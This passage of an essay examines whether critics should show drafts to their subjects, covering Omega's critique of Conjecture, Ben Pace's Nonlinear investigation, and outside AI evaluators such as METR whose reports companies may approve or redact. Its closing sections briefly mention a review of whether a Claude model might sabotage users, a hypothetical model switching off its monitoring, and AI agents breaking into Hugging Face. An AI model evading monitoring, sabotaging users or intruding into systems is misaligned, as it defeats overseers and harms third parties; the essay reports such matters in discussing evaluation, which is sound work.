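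Anonymous sources caused more trouble in Omega's next critique, which covered the London AI safety startup Conjecture and appeared in June 2023. Omega called Conjecture's research low quality and reported complaints that the company and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had misrepresented themselves to funders and governments. Omega gave few details because the sources had asked for confidentiality, and it acknowledged that this made it difficult for Conjecture to answer.

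Conjecture's leaders saw the draft and called it a "hit piece". They declined to answer it line by line, partly because the draft obscured the details of private conversations. The director of Lakeside Nets could send receipts because she knew which count the writer disputed. A company accused of misleading an unnamed official at an unspecified meeting can deny the charge, but it doesn't know which meeting's records to send. A right to comment does little to help it answer that kind of claim, however much notice the critic gives.

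Omega printed Conjecture's full reply in an appendix, followed by a list of changes. Omega had made the tone more neutral, especially about Leahy, and stated more clearly that he had publicly admitted an early research mistake. They had also removed a reference to one private conversation and some details of Conjecture's growth plans. Conjecture had complained that most of the critique came from confidential discussions with funders. Omega denied this, saying that more than 90 percent was based on public information and their own impressions.

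Public comments then led Omega to change its advice. One reader objected that telling alignment researchers not to join Conjecture required much stronger evidence. Another replied that people recommend employers on almost no evidence, so a warning should not have to meet a higher standard, and the first reader largely agreed. Omega still revised the advice to recommend most other AI safety organizations above Conjecture and to describe the few people for whom Conjecture might be the best option. Omega also added specific questions about Conjecture's research plans that Conjecture had not answered.

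*Against anonymous hit pieces*, a response on the Forum, appealed to the right to face one's accuser and warned that anonymous calls for an organization to stop hiring or raising money could be abused. Showing Conjecture the draft did not answer this objection, because Conjecture still did not know who had written it. But Omega thought signing their names would be professionally unwise, and might not have published at all without anonymity.

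### What review costs a critic

In *Elizabeth's quick takes*, the blogger Elizabeth wrote that she had been wary of the norm and expected it to take a lot of time. She tested this with a post that mentioned many people and organizations. She wrote to 12 email addresses, sent one Facebook message and made one open call for information. Ten of these 14 attempts got a reply by the start of the next day, and more than half of those replies came within a few hours. Three organizations had not answered when she published, seven days after emailing them, and the post mentioned only one of them negatively.

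Elizabeth removed at least two examples, clarified two points and added some information in response to the replies. She did not count her hours, but found the process easier than expected. It did cause some stress, and one person became anxious on seeing a paragraph that was positive but full of unfinished notes. Elizabeth thought the replies were faster than usual because nobody had more than a few paragraphs to check, so an organization facing a critique as long as Omega's would probably need more time.

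On 15 June 2023, Lizka Vaintrob of CEA, which runs the EA Forum, published *Productive criticism*, a guide with two template emails. Vaintrob suggested giving organizations a week or two before publication, but warned that long delays can amount to a silent veto. Vaintrob advised critics to tell the organization the publication date and whether they were willing to change the text, and said they could limit the discussion to a single exchange and write from a pseudonymous account. Vaintrob wanted showing criticism to organizations first to be a soft norm, which critics could ignore if the matter was urgent or if they expected pressure or hostility. The Forum would not ban anyone for skipping it.

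The guide also encourages critics to tell readers what they changed after the organization reviewed the draft. A critic might note that they made minor factual edits, or that the organization disproved the original complaint and the post is now about something else. GAO has a similar duty to disclose significant changes, but for critics this is voluntary. Vaintrob acknowledged that review could still soften a post so much that readers would not realize the author thought a project was counterproductive.

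One commenter on the guide said organizations should be willing to talk before a critic starts writing, because a critic who has spent 30 hours polishing a post does not want to discover new facts at the end. Another commenter, when writing criticism, corrects plain errors before publication. If a counterargument from the subject fails to convince them, they copy it into a box inside the post, which keeps the disagreement visible and lets the subject have the last word there.

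The debate continued after Kaufman's post and the guide. In early 2025, Vetted Causes, a group that reviews charities, twice asked the Forum for guidance, first about its concerns with contacting charities before publishing reviews, and then about keeping to its timeline after a charity had not objected. Commenters on both requests linked to *Run Posts By Orgs*. Under Kaufman's proposal, a charity's silence does not delay publication, and he had told McGuire that politeness did not require several emails or more than a week's wait. McGuire still encouraged critics to follow up if a post could do serious damage, in case the first message had gone to a junk folder.

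A later Forum poll, *Poll advance notice of critical posts*, tried to define the disagreement more precisely. It covered only criticism that could materially damage a reputation if people read it without a response, and excluded ordinary disagreements and comments on an organization's own recent publications. It defined "meaningful advance notice" as enough time to have a reply ready, with no duty to negotiate or edit. One voter first rated the practice as much closer to optional, but after reading the definition properly decided that critics should give notice of anything that could damage a reputation, unless doing so would compromise a source or there was a real safety issue.

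## Subjects who can threaten or restrict the writer: Nonlinear and the AI companies

In 2018 Alexey Guzey wrote a critique of William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded CEA. He sent a draft to Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison, and asked her to keep it confidential. MacAskill got the draft from Wise anyway and used it to prepare a public reply instead of sending Guzey comments. Neither of them told Guzey. The leak came to light because MacAskill's reply answered passages that Guzey had cut before publication.

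A critic can ask for a draft to be kept confidential but can't enforce this. People still dispute whether Wise leaked Guzey's draft by accident. Either way, MacAskill got advance notice that Guzey had not chosen to give him, and readers got a reply to claims they had never seen.

### Six months of research and a three-hour call

Nonlinear is a small organization that helps start AI safety projects. Its co-founders are Kat Woods and the brothers Emerson and Drew Spartz. In early 2023 Woods and Drew Spartz applied to visit an office that Ben Pace managed for Lightcone. Pace heard that two former employees, whom he later called Alice and Chloe, had been very unhappy at Nonlinear and were afraid to say so.

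In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), Pace writes that on 7 March he wanted to post a one-paragraph warning to people who used the office. A contact persuaded him not to, for fear of what might happen to Alice and Chloe, and also asked him not to speak to Woods. Pace refused the second request because he was considering withdrawing her invitation and wanted to hear her side first.

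He then spent about 320 hours investigating. He finished a first draft on 15 June, and on 30 August Alice and Chloe agreed in writing that he could publish. He did not tell Nonlinear that he was going to publish until after that, less than a week before the planned date, when he also sent it a list of concerns. About 60 hours before publication, he discussed the list with the three co-founders for three hours. They told him it contained exaggerations and fabrications, and asked for a week to gather evidence. Pace and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said no.

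Pace sent Emerson Spartz a summary of the co-founders' answers, and Spartz replied "Good summary!". The summary appears in Pace's *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023), so Nonlinear in effect approved the account of its own position, but it saw the rest of the draft only just before publication. Nonlinear later said that roughly the first fifth of the draft contained 14 allegations that were new to it. Habryka answered that he had compared the draft with the emailed list and found no major claim missing from the list.

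The day before publication, Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, read the draft and warned that parts of it were false. Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent records of messages relevant to another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post.

Emerson Spartz also threatened to sue Pace and Lightcone for libel if they published the post "as is". He later said he had meant that they should wait a week, and that he had put this request in bold. Habryka and several readers thought he meant that they had to change the text. Waiting a week would have given Nonlinear more notice and a better chance to comment, while letting it veto any sentence it called libelous, under threat of a lawsuit, would have been close to giving it a right to approve the post. The email can be read either way, and nobody at Lightcone checked which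 he wanted by offering to wait.

Pace published on 7 September 2023. By 11 September Nonlinear had said it disputed 85 of his claims, and on 12 December it published a full reply.

### Lightcone's reasons for not waiting

Habryka's main argument was that the sources were in danger until the post was out, because few people notice when an organization calls a critic's employer or threatens legal action during a private dispute. Once the dispute is public, the critic can ask for help. Alice had shown Pace messages from Woods that he read as a veiled threat to her career. Nonlinear replied in December that Woods had only warned that she would defend herself against falsehoods by telling her own side. But Pace had to decide in September, when his sources were frightened and the messages seemed to justify their fear.

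Lightcone had also agreed on the publication date with five to ten sources and witnesses, many of whom wanted to know exactly when to expect trouble. Moving the date would have broken a promise to people who had taken a risk by talking.

On this view, the threat to sue was a reason to publish. A small organization can be ruined by defending a libel case even if it wins, and if a threat delays publication by a week, the next organization that faces criticism has a reason to threaten a suit too. Habryka thought the case clearly fell under Kaufman's exception for feared retaliation.

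Habryka also worried more generally about talking to subjects at all. People who had meant to warn others about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, sometimes spoke to him first and came away disarmed, although Bankman-Fried had not really answered their concerns. Habryka had kept his own doubts about FTX mostly to himself, and he considers this one of the worst mistakes of his career. He argued that a request to wait a week sounds reasonable, but that several such requests together stop most people from publishing anything.

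Pace doubted that the promised evidence would change his mind. Nonlinear mostly wanted to show that Alice had lied, but much of his evidence came from Chloe and others. He had also told readers at the top of the post that he had searched for negative information, so they could take that into account.

Habryka's argument about time is weaker. He estimated that a week's delay would mean losing about 40 hours of work, because it is hard to concentrate on anything else just before publishing. By his own account, Lightcone's staff had already spent close to 1,000 hours on the investigation, so the delay would have added about 4 percent.

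### The case for giving Nonlinear its week

The most detailed criticism came from a law student who had never heard of Nonlinear until that December. *Effective Aspersions* (2023) opens with an imaginary New York Times investigation of effective altruism. The reporters spend six months collecting only negative information, pay their sources, and refuse CEA a short delay to prove that some claims are false. Members of the movement would be furious at the newspaper, but most of those who commented on Pace's post had thanked him. (Pace paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each after publishing.)

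The essay's central argument is that Lightcone had not heard enough from the people who could have known what happened. Only five people had been present at the events behind many of the worst claims. Lightcone had talked at length with two of them and with people who had heard their stories, but had given the other three a single call, with the publication date already fixed. Hundreds more hours of interviews with outsiders could not have made up for this. The essay argues that a story is not ready if the writer is likely to receive material facts that contradict it, however long the writer has worked on it.

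Fear of retaliation is not enough reason to refuse a delay. Almost everyone who gives a reporter damaging information is afraid of it, so by that standard hardly any subject of a serious accusation would get a delay. Publishing on schedule could not prevent retaliation either, since Nonlinear already knew about the post and who Alice and Chloe were. The two had also been telling others about their experiences for about a year before the post.

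Pace's warning about one-sidedness didn't solve the problem either. Readers can't easily judge how much to discount a list of vivid accusations, especially when the writer vouches for the accusers. A disclaimer may not protect the writer legally, since under a widely accepted summary of American common law, people who repeat a defamatory claim can be liable even if they name the source and say they don't believe it.

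The essay also defends the threat to sue. Nonlinear believed that Lightcone was about to do it irreversible harm with claims that Nonlinear could disprove. Lightcone would not look at the proof, but a court would have had to. A writer who receives such a threat should therefore recheck every claim instead of hurrying to publish.

To test the standard, the law student worked with Habryka on a hypothetical version of the case and put it to three journalists. Katie Herzog said she would have delayed publication whether or not anyone had threatened to sue. Jesse Singal thought it depended on how well the group could support its objections, and would have pressed it for specifics without letting it delay indefinitely. Helen Lewis of The Atlantic said that whether to grant more time was a judgment call. She added that an investigation "isn't done until it's done", so she would have been very wary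 of promising sources a publication date.

This is less one-sided than the essay's conclusion that Lightcone should retract the post. Only Herzog clearly chose delay, and Herzog and Singal were the law student's bosses. But Lewis's answer weakens one of Lightcone's best arguments. The promise to sources deserved respect, but Lightcone made it before hearing Nonlinear's response to the full list, and so left itself no time to learn from that response.

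### What a week could have changed

Greenberg's late messages were about a few sentences on food. Pace had written that Alice was sick with Covid in a foreign country, that nobody in the house was willing to go out and get her vegan food, and that she barely ate for two days before giving up being vegan. In the next paragraph, Pace reported that Nonlinear disputed this and claimed to have bought her vegan burgers, and that Alice denied receiving any. But Pace stated Alice's version as fact and attributed the competing version to Nonlinear, so a reader would naturally trust Alice's more.

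Soon after publication, Nonlinear released messages from December 2021 in *One example of the evidence we're gathering*. On the first day, Woods offered to cook oatmeal, quinoa or other vegan food in the house. Alice wanted a vegan burger from Burger King. Drew Spartz didn't want fast food and went to a restaurant that had only salads for Alice, who told him it was fine not to bring anything. But Woods, who was also sick, had gone out and bought mashed potatoes, which she cooked for Alice. They got her more food the next day.

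The journalist Kelsey Piper read the messages and thought Alice might not have been lying. Alice had been hungry and dependent on the people she lived with, and had repeatedly asked for a particular meal without getting it. She could easily have remembered this as nobody being willing to go out. Woods replied that there was a big difference between not getting the food you want and being refused food. Both points seem right. The messages contradict the claim that nobody would go out, but they don't show that Alice ate well or that she made the story up.

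Nonlinear already had these messages and said that it took hours, not weeks, to assemble them. Habryka later said that evidence sent 12 to 24 hours before publication could probably have gone into the post. With another week, Pace could have written something like this:

> Alice says that nobody would get her the food she asked for. Messages show that Woods offered to cook for her and brought her mashed potatoes.

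This is still a complaint, but no longer one that people left a sick woman to go hungry. Pace could have made half of the correction without delaying publication, by adding "Alice says". Habryka later agreed that the post should have attributed more of its claims this way.

The week would probably not have changed Pace's overall judgment, which rested mainly on how hurt and frightened both women seemed to him, but it might have changed his readers' judgment. After seeing the messages, one commenter found it more plausible that Woods had been right to distrust Alice. Pace treated the food story as one detail among many, but readers also used it to decide whether to believe Alice.

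A week would not have been enough to settle everything. Nonlinear's full reply took almost 14 weeks and came with an appendix of about 200 pages, so after seven days it might well have asked for more time. Lightcone could have limited this risk by promising to consider anything that arrived within a week and then publish regardless. The sources would have had to wait seven more days, which is a real drawback if they were in danger. Habryka later leaned slightly toward thinking that waiting would have been better, though he still objected to the threats. Waiting does seem the better choice, because the food claim was serious, the evidence was easy to check, and Lightcone knew that more was coming.

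### OpenAI approves a report on GPT-5

Nonlinear could threaten Pace, but he had never signed an agreement letting it block publication. Outside evaluators of AI models often sign such agreements because they need confidential information from the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve its public report. OpenAI's approval covered the whole text, whereas Pew could veto only its funders' comments on pending legislation.

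Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed before publication: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that was not meant to serve as robust formal oversight.

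Judging by this list, OpenAI used its right to approve much as it would have used a right to redact. Most readers of a reviewed text are told less than this. But the list covers only what METR took out, so it would not include anything METR may have decided not to write.

In 2026 METR also reviewed reports on its own risks by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic decided what to remove from its own text, and METR saw what it had removed. METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, and assessed how much Anthropic had redacted and whether the reasons it gave publicly were good. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

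METR tries to tell readers where its conclusions depend on evidence they can't see. Readers no longer have to rely on the company's claim that a redaction was necessary, though they still have to trust METR's account of what the hidden evidence shows.

### No veto, but redactions and delays

The newest agreements give companies less control over the final text. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

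In November OpenAI (2026) followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies therefore have a right to redact and neither has a right to approve. To use the first, they have to see the text before it appears, so they also get advance notice and at least an informal chance to comment. Suppose that an evaluator has drafted this passage about an invented model:

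> The model switched off its monitoring in 9 of 300 tests. An internal memo shows that managers knew this in May. They should have postponed the release.

Under the GPT-5 arrangement, the company could have blocked publication of all of this. Under the newer terms, it cannot remove the last sentence merely because it dislikes it, but it might still redact the memo as confidential. The criticism of the managers would then be as poorly supported as the warning about Lakeside Nets. An evaluator can reduce this problem by marking the redaction and telling readers that the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

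Asking for a delay doesn't give a company the right to block a report, and the request can be reasonable. If the report describes a security flaw, for example, the company should have time to fix it. But AI companies often replace their models within months. If a report comes out after the model's successor, it may be accurate and complete but too late to help people decide whether to use the model.

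### Influence without a veto

An evaluator who has the final say over a report may still want the company's cooperation for the next one. METR published a proposal in July 2026 on how outsiders could investigate AI agents that act against people's intentions, including the access they might need. In August it investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI company is likely to hold much of the evidence about an incident like this, such as the agents' reasoning and messages. Unlike GAO, an evaluator working under a voluntary agreement can't compel the company to share it.

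This can influence even an evaluator who cares only about informing the public. Let b be the value to readers of a blunt sentence in the current report, A the value of all the later reports that continued access would make possible, and p the added chance that the sentence costs the evaluator this access. Softening it looks worthwhile when:

p × A > b

If b is 1 and A is 50, even a 3 percent chance is enough, because the expected loss is 1.5. Removing the company's veto changes none of these numbers. Better access makes A larger, so the arrangement that lets METR learn the most about Anthropic may also give METR the strongest reason to be polite.

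However, a company that expelled an evaluator after a harsh report would attract attention, especially if it had publicly promised not to veto anything, which should keep p low. An evaluator known for being soft would also be less useful to everyone, including a company that wants the public to believe a favorable report. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's cooperation would probably not close it, though the money would not give it access to confidential records that a company refuses to share.

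Using several evaluators, as OpenAI now does, should also help, because one can report what another has softened. But this works only if their scopes overlap, and the company has to agree to each scope. The company also chooses whom to invite, so it can leave a blunt evaluator out of the next round without asking for a change to a draft.
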